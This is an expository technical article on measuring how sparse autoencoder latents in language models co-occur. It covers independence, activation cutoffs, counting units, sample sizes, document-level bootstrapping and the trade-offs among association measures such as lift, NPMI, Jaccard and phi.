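# Measuring how sparse autoencoder latents co-occur

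## Sparse autoencoders, supports and what independence means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and at each layer it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. A single coordinate of that vector often responds to several unrelated things. The SAE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and many of those directions have a meaning that a person can name, such as days of the week.

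Each direction on the list, together with its weight, is a latent. On any one token almost all latents have weight zero. Researchers who study co-occurrence ask which latents are non-zero on the same tokens, and whether this happens more or less often than it would if the latents were independent. Their vocabulary comes partly from interpretability research and partly from the older theory of dictionary learning, and the two fields use different letters for nearly the same objects.

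### The encoder, the decoder and active latents

Let $y$ be the activation vector, with $n$ coordinates. (Most SAE papers call it $x$, a letter that dictionary learning reserves for something else.) An SAE of width $m$ has an encoder, which turns $y$ into a code $z$ with $m$ entries, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation of $y$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

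The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned in training, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ in activation space, so the decoder computes $\hat{y} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. Latent $i$ consists of the entry $z_i$ and the direction $d_i$, and the directions of all the latents form the SAE's dictionary. Training moves $\hat{y}$ towards $y$ while limiting the number of non-zero entries in $z$.

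The researcher chooses the width beforehand, and it usually far exceeds $n$. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs with widths from $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) to $2^{20}$ (about a million) for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models.

SAE designs differ in how $\sigma$ produces zeros, which determines which latents fire. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the main designs. The original uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a training penalty on the sum of the code's entries. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries on each token, so whether a latent fires depends on the size of all the others. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ entries per token across each training batch, then switches to one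 fixed threshold after training so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

With any of these, the simplest rule is to count latent $i$ as active when $z_i > 0$. Some researchers use a higher cutoff. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who measured co-occurrence in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, counted a GPT-2 latent as active only above 1.5, to reduce noise. In general, a measurement starts with a cutoff $\tau$ and an on/off variable $s_i$, which equals 1 when $z_i > \tau$ and 0 otherwise. The firing rate $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens with $s_i = 1$. L0 is the number of active latents on a token. With the same cutoff throughout, its mean over tokens is the sum of all the firing rates.

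In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained some of their TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on text embeddings, where one vector stands for a whole text. By that identity, the average firing rate in these SAEs can't exceed 64/16,384, or about 0.4 per cent. Individual rates vary widely around such an average. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" for latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens, while Barez and colleagues mention 0.01 per cent, a thousandth of that threshold, as a rate below which a latent might be considered dead.

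### Latents and features

Anyone who has the SAE and some text can compute $z$, but this doesn't show whether the language model itself uses the directions $d_i$. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from features, the conceptual building blocks that supposedly make up the model's own representations. Earlier papers had used "feature" for both. Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects it, so a curved surface could qualify. Dictionary learning needs a narrower definition, in which a feature is a single direction.

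Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their latents, according to the same survey, although the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to recur. If the model has one fixed set of features, the two SAEs can't both match it fully. A co-occurrence rate therefore mainly describes one SAE on one model and one body of text. Two latents may fire together because two things tend to come up together in the text, or because training produced two near-copies of the same direction. The survey notes that such duplicates tend to activate together.

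### Where the activations are supposed to come from

Dictionary learning starts from the other end, with an assumption about how the data arose. The neuroscientists Olshausen and Field introduced the problem in 1997. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, work with the following model:

$$y = A x + \text{noise}.$$

Here $A$ is an unknown matrix with $n$ rows and $M$ columns. Its columns $a_1, \dots, a_M$ are the true directions. The vector $x$ holds $M$ coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and it varies from sample to sample according to some distribution. The support of $x$ is the set of positions where it is non-zero:

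$$\operatorname{supp}(x) = \{\, i : x_i \neq 0 \,\}.$$

A support has at most $k$ members, with $k$ much smaller than $M$. The task is to recover $A$ from many samples of $y$ alone.

A dictionary $A$ with more columns than rows, $M > n$, is overcomplete, and $y$ then does not determine $x$ even when $A$ is known. For example, a dictionary in the plane could have the three columns $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The sample $y = (0.6, 0.8)$ equals $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2$, with support $\{1, 2\}$. It also equals $a_3$, with support $\{3\}$, and infinitely many mixtures of all three columns, so only the preference for small supports singles out $a_3$.

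Peng and colleagues apply the model to language models. They postulate that every text's representation is a combination of at most $K$ of $M$ "atomic" directions, where $M$ greatly exceeds $n$ because there are far more concepts than coordinates. They also require that $A$ never map two different codes of that sparsity to the same vector. Under this postulate, the parts of an SAE correspond to the parts of the model as follows.

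| Supposed | Measured |
|---|---|
| true direction $a_i$, a column of $A$ | decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ |
| coefficient $x_i$ | activation $z_i$ |
| support of $x$ | set of active latents |
| number of directions $M$, unknown | width $m$, the researcher's choice |

In the model of Arora and colleagues, each coefficient takes both signs because its non-zero values average to zero, whereas an SAE code is never negative. An SAE would therefore need two latents for a direction that occurred with both signs, one for each sign, and those two should hardly ever fire together.

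### Two latents in a table

For a single pair of latents, everything about their joint firing fits into a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose that over 10,000 tokens latent $i$ fires 200 times, latent $j$ fires 100 times, and both fire on 20 tokens:

| | $j$ active | $j$ silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ active | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| $i$ silent | 80 | 9,720 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

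The two are independent if the co-occurrence rate $p_{ij}$, the fraction of tokens on which both are active, equals the product of the firing rates:

$$p_{ij} = p_i\, p_j.$$

The product here is $0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.0002$, or 2 tokens in 10,000. The observed count is ten times that. Equivalently, $j$ fires on 1 per cent of all tokens but on 10 per cent of those where $i$ fires. Clarke and colleagues use this product as their baseline for how often unrelated latents would co-occur.

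One equation is enough to establish independence for the whole table. With the totals fixed, the top-left cell determines the other three, so if that cell has the value that independence implies, they all do. For on/off variables, zero covariance is therefore equivalent to independence, which is not true of variables in general. Two latents are also dependent if they fire together less often than independence implies. If the joint count were 0 where 200 was expected, the pair would be dependent, but a measurement designed to find only latents that fire together would miss it.

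### Three latents and more

With more than two latents, "independent" has several meanings. A set of latents is pairwise independent if every pair satisfies the equation above. Three-way independence adds the condition that for every triple

$$p_{ijk} = p_i\, p_j\, p_k,$$

where $p_{ijk}$ is the fraction of tokens on which all three are active. Full independence, also called mutual independence, demands the product rule for every subset of every size.

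The stronger conditions do not follow from the weaker. The textbook case uses two fair coin tosses and a third variable that is 1 when exactly one toss lands heads. Any two of the three are independent, yet any two determine the third. A sparse version looks more like SAE data. Suppose three latents each fire on 100 of 1,000 tokens, in these patterns:

| Active latents | Tokens in the example | Tokens under full independence |
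|---|---|---|
| none | 720 | 729 |
| one particular latent alone | 90 | 81 |
| one particular pair, without the third | 0 | 9 |
| all three | 10 | 1 |

Each middle row covers three cases, because there are three latents and three pairs. Each pair is active together on exactly 10 tokens, the same 10 on which all three fire, and independence predicts $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 10$. Every two-by-two table therefore shows exact independence, so no statistic computed from pairs alone can detect the dependence among the three latents. But they all fire together ten times as often as they would if they were jointly independent, and whenever two are active, the third is too.

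The cost of checking rises quickly. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs and about 730 billion triples, and most triples will never occur in any sample of text that someone can afford to process. So the practical temptation is to measure pairs and talk about independence without qualification. For recovery theory the gap matters. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, show that samples can pin down the dictionary when every triple of directions appears together at least occasionally, and they construct a case where every pair does so and the dictionary still can't be identified. (Appearing together occasionally is a far weaker requirement than three-way independence.)

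### Firing and strength

A code records which entries are non-zero and how large they are. Two latents can be dependent in one of these respects without being dependent in the other. They might fire independently, yet on the tokens where both are active, one is always weak when the other is strong. Another pair might always fire together but with unrelated strengths, and only this second pair has dependent supports.

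Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan model the support and the values separately. They first draw a support from one distribution, then draw each non-zero value independently from another. Arora and colleagues likewise state one condition on how often indices share a support and another on the values given the support.

Correlating raw activations, which is an obvious thing to do with SAE output, mixes the two. With zero as the cutoff, let $\mu_i$ be the mean strength of latent $i$ when it is active, and let $\mu_{ij}$ be the mean of the product $z_i z_j$ over tokens where both are. The covariance of the raw activations is then

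$$\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = p_{ij}\,\mu_{ij} - p_i\, p_j\, \mu_i\, \mu_j.$$

If $\mu_{ij} = \mu_i \mu_j$, the covariance is proportional to $p_{ij} - p_i p_j$, and its sign depends only on the supports. Otherwise, the sign can be misleading. For example, if two latents fire together twice as often as they would if independent, but their mean product is half of $\mu_i \mu_j$, their covariance is exactly zero. Converting activations to on/off variables first avoids this problem, and strengths can then be studied on the tokens where both latents fire. Strength still affects the on/off variables slightly, because at a cutoff of 1.5, for example, a latent that fires only weakly when another is active is counted as off.

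### Why measure it

One reason to measure co-occurrence is that it can affect how latents should be interpreted. Researchers usually interpret latents one at a time, by looking at the texts on which each one fires and describing what those texts have in common. Clarke and colleagues point out that latents that co-occur strongly may have to be interpreted together, since the meaning could lie in the combination. In one of their Gemma examples, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" fire together on "many of". Most latents in their data behaved independently, only a small fraction formed clusters, and most latents inside the clusters were still readable on their own. But someone who wants to use an individual latent still needs to know whether it belongs to a cluster.

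The other reason comes from theory. Several algorithms provably recover $A$ from samples in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs make assumptions about supports. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan write that earlier algorithms "crucially rely on strong distributional assumptions" about both supports and values. Results about SAEs rely on similar assumptions. The identifiability theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns when two trained SAEs must agree, requires, among other things, support distributions rich enough to isolate concepts.

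It is easy to see why some such assumption is unavoidable. Peng and colleagues observe that two features that always occur together cannot be disentangled. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$x_i a_i + x_j a_j = x_i\,(a_i - \lambda a_j) + (x_j + \lambda x_i)\, a_j.$$

The right-hand side replaces $a_i$ with a different direction but still reproduces the same vector with two non-negative coefficients, as the left-hand side does. If $i$ and $j$ are active on exactly the same samples, the data give no reason to prefer either description. A sample that contains $i$ without $j$ favors the true dictionary, which describes it with one coefficient, while the altered dictionary needs two. Samples with $j$ alone rule out the reverse alteration, which changes $a_j$, but they don't rule out this one because both dictionaries describe them equally well. If a feature never appears without some broader one, part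 of the ambiguity remains however much data there is.

Exact coincidence is an extreme case, and the published theorems assume much more than its absence. It remains unclear how much of this is necessary. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan noted in 2018 that nobody knew whether the strong assumptions were needed even with unlimited computing time, so a dictionary whose supports violate them may still be recoverable. Another difficulty is that the assumptions concern the support of $x$, which nobody observes, while every measurement concerns the support of $z$.

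## Counting joint firings

To find the support of $z$, a researcher runs text through the language model, applies the SAE to each activation vector and records which latents are active. The co-occurrence rates depend on what the researcher counts as firing together, how strong a firing must be to count, and which tokens and latents the researcher leaves out.

### The unit of counting

Clarke and colleagues count two latents as co-occurring when both are active on the same token. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) counts them when both fire within the same block of 256 tokens. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses whole documents, all shorter than 2,048 tokens. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) starts with the sentences of a biology textbook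 and builds up to paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. In any unit larger than a token, a latent counts as present if its activation exceeds the cutoff on at least one token.

Two latents active on the same token are both part of the SAE's description of a single vector, while two active in the same block may have only the subject of the text in common. Token and block counts can therefore give opposite results. For example, latents for opening and closing brackets would almost never fire on the same token, yet they would share nearly every block in which either appears. Block counts also include the same-token cases. Jiang and colleagues found that some pairs shared documents mostly because they fired on the same or consecutive tokens, and they treat such pairs as trivial when looking for links between separate concepts.

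A larger unit also raises every firing rate. If a latent's firings were spread independently over tokens, the fraction of blocks of $B$ tokens containing it would be

$$q_i = 1 - (1 - p_i)^B.$$

A latent with $p_i = 0.001$ would then appear in 23 per cent of 256-token blocks and 87 per cent of 2,048-token documents. A latent with $p_i = 0.01$ would appear in 92 per cent of the blocks. Real firings clump, so the true figures are lower, but a frequent latent can still appear in almost every block or document, which leaves little variation to measure.

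In dictionary learning theory, the unit for counting joint firings is whatever produces one sample $y$. For an SAE trained on token activations, that unit is the token, so only same-token counts bear directly on the theory's assumptions about supports. For the text-embedding SAEs of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, the unit is the whole text.

### The activation threshold

Clarke and colleagues chose a cutoff of 1.5 for GPT-2 Small, while Li and colleagues, studying Gemma 2 2B, count a latent as firing when its activation exceeds 1. The two cutoffs aren't comparable because activation vectors differ in size between models and layers, and because the scale of $z_i$ depends partly on a convention: doubling the length of $d_i$ and halving $z_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In a JumpReLU SAE, a cutoff below a latent's learned threshold has no effect on which activations count as firings.

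Raising the cutoff to $\tau$ lowers the firing rate to

$$p_i(\tau) = p_i(0)\,\Pr(z_i > \tau \mid z_i > 0).$$

A cutoff lowers a latent's firing rate by an amount that depends on how strongly the latent usually fires. Suppose the strengths of two latents, when active, follow exponential distributions with means of 5 and 0.5. A cutoff of 1.5 keeps 74 per cent of the first latent's firings and 5 per cent of the second's. If the second fired on one token in 1,000 before the cutoff, it now fires on one in 20,000, and a latent that was already rare may disappear from the data. Two latents as weak as the second, with unrelated strengths, would keep only about one in 400 of their joint firings. The number expected under independence falls by the same factor, so the ratio of observed to expected joint firings stays correct on average, but it is calculated from very few tokens.

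When the strengths are related, the ratio itself changes. In the Gemma cluster for quantities, Clarke and colleagues found that the "some of" latent weakens and the "all of" latent strengthens as the text moves from "many of" to "almost all of". A token where the two latents have strengths of 4 and 1 counts as a joint firing at a cutoff of zero but as a single firing at 1.5. A high cutoff therefore removes the joint firings at both ends of such a continuum.

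Winnicki and colleagues give each latent its own threshold based on the distribution of its scores over sentences, with safeguards for rare latents. This lets latents that are always weak still count as firing. But if the threshold were set at a fixed percentile of those scores, it would determine the firing rate in advance, so the rate would no longer be a measurement.

A cutoff of zero matches the definition of the support, so it makes sense to count joint firings at zero first and then repeat the count at one or two higher cutoffs. If an association vanishes at the higher cutoffs, it depended on weak firings. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a check of this kind for a sparse code that can take negative values. It compares results for all non-zero values, positive values only and negative values only.

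### Tokens and latents to leave out

Language models use special tokens to mark the beginning and end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Clarke and colleagues found that the beginning-of-sequence token in Gemma 2 2B drove co-occurrence strong enough to disrupt their clustering procedure. They then excluded all activity on beginning, end and padding tokens when computing firing rates and co-occurrence rates for that model. GPT-2 Small didn't have this problem because its SAEs were trained without the beginning token.

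A model that reads from left to right has no earlier text at the first position, so a start-of-text marker there always produces the same activation vector and the same active latents. Suppose a sample of 2.048 million tokens consists of 2,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens, each beginning with the marker. Any two latents that fire on the marker fire together 2,000 times. If each also fires independently on one in 1,000 ordinary tokens, those tokens add only about two joint firings. If 100 latents fire on the marker, all 4,950 pairs among them look closely linked.

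Dropping the first position of each context may not be enough. One of Clarke and colleagues' published Gemma text samples has a beginning marker in the middle, where one document ends and another starts. The safe method is to exclude special tokens by identity, wherever they appear. When the unit is a sentence or block, this exclusion must come before the on/off decision, since a single marker can make a latent count as present in the whole unit. Winnicki and colleagues remove special tokens before they take a latent's maximum over the sentence.

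Padding distorts the result even if no latent fires on it. Write $N$ for the number of tokens, $n_i$ for the firings of latent $i$ and $n_{ij}$ for the joint firings. The ratio of observed to expected is

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j} = \frac{N\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,n_j}.$$

If half of the tokens are silent padding, $N$ is twice what it should be, and so is the ratio for every pair.

Some latents also need separate treatment. A dead latent has $n_i = 0$, which leaves the ratio undefined. Clarke and colleagues attribute spikes in their plots of co-occurrence in large SAEs to latents that are very rare and possibly dead. A latent that fires on half of all tokens has high joint counts with almost every other latent, but its ratio can't exceed 2 because $p_{ij}$ can't be larger than either firing rate. Excluding a latent, unlike excluding a token, doesn't change the counts for any other pair, so the researcher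 can exclude latents after counting and report how many were excluded.

Winnicki and colleagues require a minimum support rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ in the textbook and also drop the fifth of each layer's latents with the lowest support. Their graphs therefore can't show how the rarest latents behave.

### The matrix product

Put the on/off variables into a matrix $S$ with one row per token and one column per latent, so that $s_{ti} = 1$ if latent $i$ is active on token $t$. All the counts come from one product:

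$$C = S^\top S, \qquad C_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} s_{ti}\, s_{tj}.$$

The diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ is $n_i$, and the off-diagonal entry $C_{ij}$ is $n_{ij}$. These counts and $N$ determine the two-by-two table for every pair. Winnicki and colleagues compute the same product with sentences or larger units as the rows.

The whole matrix $S$ need not be in memory at once, because $C$ is the sum of the products for separate batches. Clarke and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, so a sample of 2.048 million tokens takes 500 batches. The computation is modest if the software skips the zeros. A token with 30 active latents, roughly where the mean levelled off in their wider GPT-2 SAEs, increases $30^2 = 900$ cells of $C$ by 1 each. The whole sample then takes about 1.8 billion additions, or somewhat more if the number of active latents varies. A multiplication that includes the zeros takes about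 $5 \times 10^{15}$ steps at width 49,152.

Memory is a tighter limit, since $C$ has $m^2$ cells however sparse the code is. With four bytes per count, the sizes are:

| Width | Cells in $C$ | Full matrix | One triangle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 268 million | 1.07 GB | 0.54 GB |
| 49,152 | 2.42 billion | 9.66 GB | 4.83 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 TB | 2.2 TB |

The triangle is enough because $C$ is symmetric. The matrices for the first two widths fit on a single large graphics processor. At a million latents, the researcher has to either store only the non-zero cells or work with a subset of the dictionary. 16-bit floating-point numbers can't represent every whole number above 2,048, so larger counts stored in that format can be wrong without any warning.

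$S$ itself is worth keeping. A list of about 30 latent indices per token takes up around 250 MB for this sample, compared with 100 GB for the full grid at width 49,152 with one byte per cell. Storing the strengths as well roughly doubles the size of the list and allows a recount at any higher cutoff without running the model again. Each token should also have a document number, for counting in larger units and estimating errors.

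### How many tokens a rare pair needs

If latents $i$ and $j$ are independent, the expected number of joint firings is $E = N p_i p_j$. Because this is a product of two small numbers, it shrinks quickly as latents become rarer. If tokens were independent samples, the chance of seeing no joint firing at all would be about $e^{-E}$. For two latents with the same firing rate, the figures are:

| Firing rate of each | Expected joint firings in 2.048 million tokens | Chance of none | Tokens needed to expect 3 | Tokens needed to expect 100 |
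|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 205 | practically zero | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 2 | 13% | 3 million | 100 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 98% | 300 million | 10 billion |

A count of zero for two latents of rate 0.0001 is therefore no evidence that they avoid each other. With three expected joint firings, the chance of seeing none is 5 per cent, which might be enough for a single pair chosen in advance. Scanning all 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents requires about 19 expected joint firings per pair to keep the number of accidental zeros below one. Measuring the ratio to within about 10 per cent requires about 100 joint firings.

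Clarke and colleagues found that many latents co-occur much more rarely than independence predicts, but some of this apparent shortfall in wide SAEs must come from small expected counts. At width 49,152 with 30 active latents, the average firing rate is about 0.0006, and two latents with that rate have an expected joint count of 0.76. Even if the latents fired independently, nearly half of such pairs would have a joint count of zero, which is below the expectation.

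Rare pairs also produce false positives. If two latents of rate 0.0001 fire together just once, their observed count is 49 times the expected count. Ten thousand independent latents with that rate form 50 million pairs, about a million of which would fire together at least once by chance. A list sorted by the ratio of observed to expected counts would be full of these coincidences. One remedy is to keep only the pairs whose expected count reaches some minimum, such as 5. Setting a minimum for the observed count instead would discard the pairs that fire together much less often than expected.

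Counting over larger units, such as blocks, makes rare pairs easier to study, but it measures whether two latents fire in the same block rather than on the same token. Li and colleagues used 50,000 documents with at most four blocks each, which gives up to 200,000 blocks, or 51 million tokens. In a sample of that size, two independent latents with a rate of 0.0001 per token and evenly spread firings would both fire on an expected 0.5 tokens and in about 128 blocks.

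### Resampling by document

All these figures treat tokens as independent draws, which they aren't. A document about chess activates chess latents again and again, and a repeated line of boilerplate activates the same combination each time. For a given pair, let $\rho$ be the correlation between two tokens of the same document in whether both latents fire. With $b$ tokens per document, the sample is worth roughly

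$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (b - 1)\rho}$$

independent tokens when estimating $p_{ij}$. Even with $\rho = 0.01$ and $b = 1{,}024$, the 2.048 million tokens are worth only about 180,000.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that draws whole documents:

1. For each document $d$, record the number of tokens, the firings of each latent and the joint firings of the pair.
2. From the $D$ documents in the sample, draw $D$ at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
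3. Add up the counts of the drawn documents and compute the co-occurrence statistic from the totals.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Suppose two latents fire together 50 times where independence predicts two, but all 50 cases come from one long list in one document. If we treat the tokens as independent, the count has a standard error of about 7, and the association looks secure. When we bootstrap by document instead, about 37 per cent of the draws omit that document, and the 95 per cent range for the joint count runs from 0 to 150.

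In matrix form, each draw replaces $C$ with $S^\top W S$, where the diagonal matrix $W$ holds the number of times each token's document was drawn. Doing this 1,000 times for every pair takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to resample only the pairs of interest. For a long list of pairs, counting the distinct documents in which each pair fires together is a quicker check. If the researcher picked the pairs for their high scores, those scores are partly due to luck, and a second set of documents gives a fairer estimate.

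The bootstrap can't show how uncertain the count is for a pair that never fired together. Every draw gives zero, so the range has no width, however few tokens there were. The expected count is still the only way to judge such a pair.

Blocks need the same treatment as tokens. Li and colleagues take only one context per document, which limits the weight of any single text, but the blocks within that context still share a subject. If the software packs several documents into one context, the boundaries between documents have to come from the document numbers, and a block shouldn't cross them.

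Sometimes even the document is too small a unit to resample. In a sample of the Pile, a large public text collection, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software, which they traced to StackExchange-style discussions, a major source in the collection. Resampling documents would preserve this association because every draw has about the same share of such discussions. Counting separately for each source would show whether the association holds elsewhere.

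## Choosing an association measure

An association measure scores a pair of latents using four counts: the number of tokens on which each latent fires ($n_i$ and $n_j$), the number on which both fire ($n_{ij}$), and the total number of tokens ($N$). Researchers can use the scores to rank millions of pairs or as edge weights in a graph. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, put the number of such measures at about 80. Different measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders, especially when latents fire at very different rates, as SAE latents do.

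### Measures that use the expected count

Lift is the co-occurrence rate divided by the rate that independence implies:

$$\text{lift}_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j} = \frac{P(j \mid i)}{p_j}.$$

Lift equals 1 for independent latents and 0 for latents that never fire together. A lift of 90 means latent $j$ is 90 times as likely to fire on a token where latent $i$ fires as on a randomly chosen token. Ecologists call this ratio the Forbes coefficient.

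Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of lift. The logarithm makes the scale symmetric, so pairs that fire together twice as often as expected and pairs that fire together half as often as expected get scores of equal size and opposite sign. Independent pairs score 0, and pairs that never fire together score minus infinity.

For a given $p_{ij}$, PMI can't exceed $-\log p_{ij}$, because neither latent can fire less often than the two fire together. Normalized PMI (NPMI) divides by that maximum:

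$$\text{NPMI}_{ij} = \frac{\log\,(p_{ij}/p_i p_j)}{-\log p_{ij}}.$$

NPMI is 1 when two latents always fire together and 0 when they are independent. For two latents with fixed firing rates, it approaches $-1$ as the rate at which they fire together goes to 0.

### Measures of shared firings

Jaccard similarity divides the tokens on which both latents fire by the tokens on which at least one does. The Dice coefficient divides the joint firings by the average of the two firing counts:

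$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}, \qquad D_{ij} = \frac{2\,n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j} = \frac{2J_{ij}}{1 + J_{ij}}.$$

Since $D$ always rises with $J$, both give the same ranking of pairs. The choice between them matters only when the size of the score matters, for example when it is used as an edge weight in a graph.

The overlap coefficient divides by the smaller count, which makes it the larger of the two conditional probabilities:

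$$O_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\min(n_i, n_j)} = \max\{P(i \mid j),\, P(j \mid i)\}.$$

Li and colleagues use the first expression and Jiang and colleagues the second, under the name "conditional occurrence", but it is one quantity. (Some recovery theorems also limit how large it may be.)

None of these three formulas contains $N$, so tokens on which neither latent fires have no effect. The drawback is that independent latents have no fixed score. Their overlap equals the firing rate of the more frequent latent, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens has an overlap of 0.5 with every latent unrelated to it.

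The simple matching coefficient is the fraction of tokens on which two latents are both active or both inactive, or $1 - p_i - p_j + 2p_{ij}$. Because SAE latents are inactive on nearly all tokens, almost every pair scores close to 1.

### The phi coefficient

The phi coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation of the two on/off variables:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}.$$

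It is 0 exactly when the latents are independent, and it equals 1 only if they fire on exactly the same tokens. When both latents are rare, the factors $1-p_i$ and $1-p_j$ are nearly 1, and the formula reduces to

$$\phi_{ij} \approx \sqrt{p_i\,p_j}\,(\text{lift}_{ij} - 1).$$

For a given lift, phi therefore shrinks as the latents become rarer.

### Three pairs in a million tokens

Three made-up pairs of latents show how much the measures differ. In the nested pair, a broad latent fires on 10,000 tokens and a narrow one on 1,000, and they fire together on 900. In the rare pair, each latent fires on 1,000 tokens, and they fire together on 100. In the exclusive pair, each latent fires on 10,000 tokens, and they never fire together.

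| | Nested pair | Rare pair | Exclusive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint firings | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected under independence | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Lift | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| PMI (natural logarithm) | 4.50 | 4.61 | $-\infty$ |
| NPMI | 0.64 | 0.50 | $-1$ |
| Jaccard | 0.089 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Dice | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Simple matching | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Phi | 0.28 | 0.10 | $-0.01$ |

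Lift and PMI rank the rare pair above the nested pair, although the rare pair's latents share only a tenth of their firings. NPMI, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi rank the nested pair higher. Simple matching also ranks the rare pair first, but two independent latents that each fired 1,000 times would also score 0.998, and even the exclusive pair scores 0.98.

Only overlap makes the nesting obvious. The nested pair's Jaccard similarity of 0.089 looks weak, and two equally frequent latents would get the same score if they shared just a sixth of their firings. For the exclusive pair, lift and NPMI are at their minimum, while phi is barely below zero. Jaccard and overlap are both 0, but they would be only 0.005 and 0.01 if the pair were independent, so they barely distinguish exclusion from independence.

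### How unequal firing rates limit the scores

Two latents can't fire together more often than the rarer one fires. They also can't avoid each other completely if their rates add up to more than 1. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds for probabilities:

$$\max(0,\; p_i + p_j - 1) \;\le\; p_{ij} \;\le\; \min(p_i, p_j).$$

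Let $i$ be the more frequent latent. With the firing rates fixed, all of the measures above rise with $p_{ij}$, so each reaches its ceiling when $j$ never fires without $i$ and $p_{ij} = p_j$. Substituting this into the formulas gives

$$J_{\max} = \frac{p_j}{p_i}, \qquad \phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_j\,(1-p_i)}{p_i\,(1-p_j)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_j}{p_i}}, \qquad \text{NPMI}_{\max} = \frac{\log p_i}{\log p_j}.$$

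If the broader latent fires on 1 per cent of tokens, a narrower latent that lies entirely inside it gets these scores:

| Rate of the narrower latent | Jaccard | Phi | NPMI | Lift | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 100 | 1 |

The nested pair's Jaccard of 0.089 is therefore close to the pair's maximum of 0.1, and its phi of 0.28 is close to the pair's maximum of 0.31.

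Pohle and colleagues attribute the problem to phi measuring how close two events are to being the same event. They call a positive dependence perfect if the less common event happens only when the other does, whether or not the two are equally common. One of their examples is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. Phi for vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, but it would have been no higher than 0.28 even if all 21 deaths had been among the unvaccinated.

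The ceiling has already complicated a study of SAEs. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 large with an extra penalty on latents whose directions a second, smaller SAE could easily reconstruct. The aim was to produce latents that each stand for one thing. Levinson's main co-occurrence measure was the average size of phi, ignoring its sign, over about 209 million pairs, and it fell by 7.5 per cent compared with an SAE trained without the penalty. (Four other SAEs trained without it averaged 0.00215, where that baseline had 0.00227. Measured against those four, the drop is only about 2 per cent.)

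Changes in firing rates alone can change phi, although Levinson argues that they can't because the formula normalizes for them. If a narrow latent fires only when a broad one does, and it becomes half as frequent while staying nested in this way, phi drops by about 29 per cent. Levinson's claim does hold for independent latents, whose phi is always 0. Levinson also checked that the two SAEs had similar distributions of firing rates, which makes a large artifact in the average less likely but is weak evidence about individual pairs.

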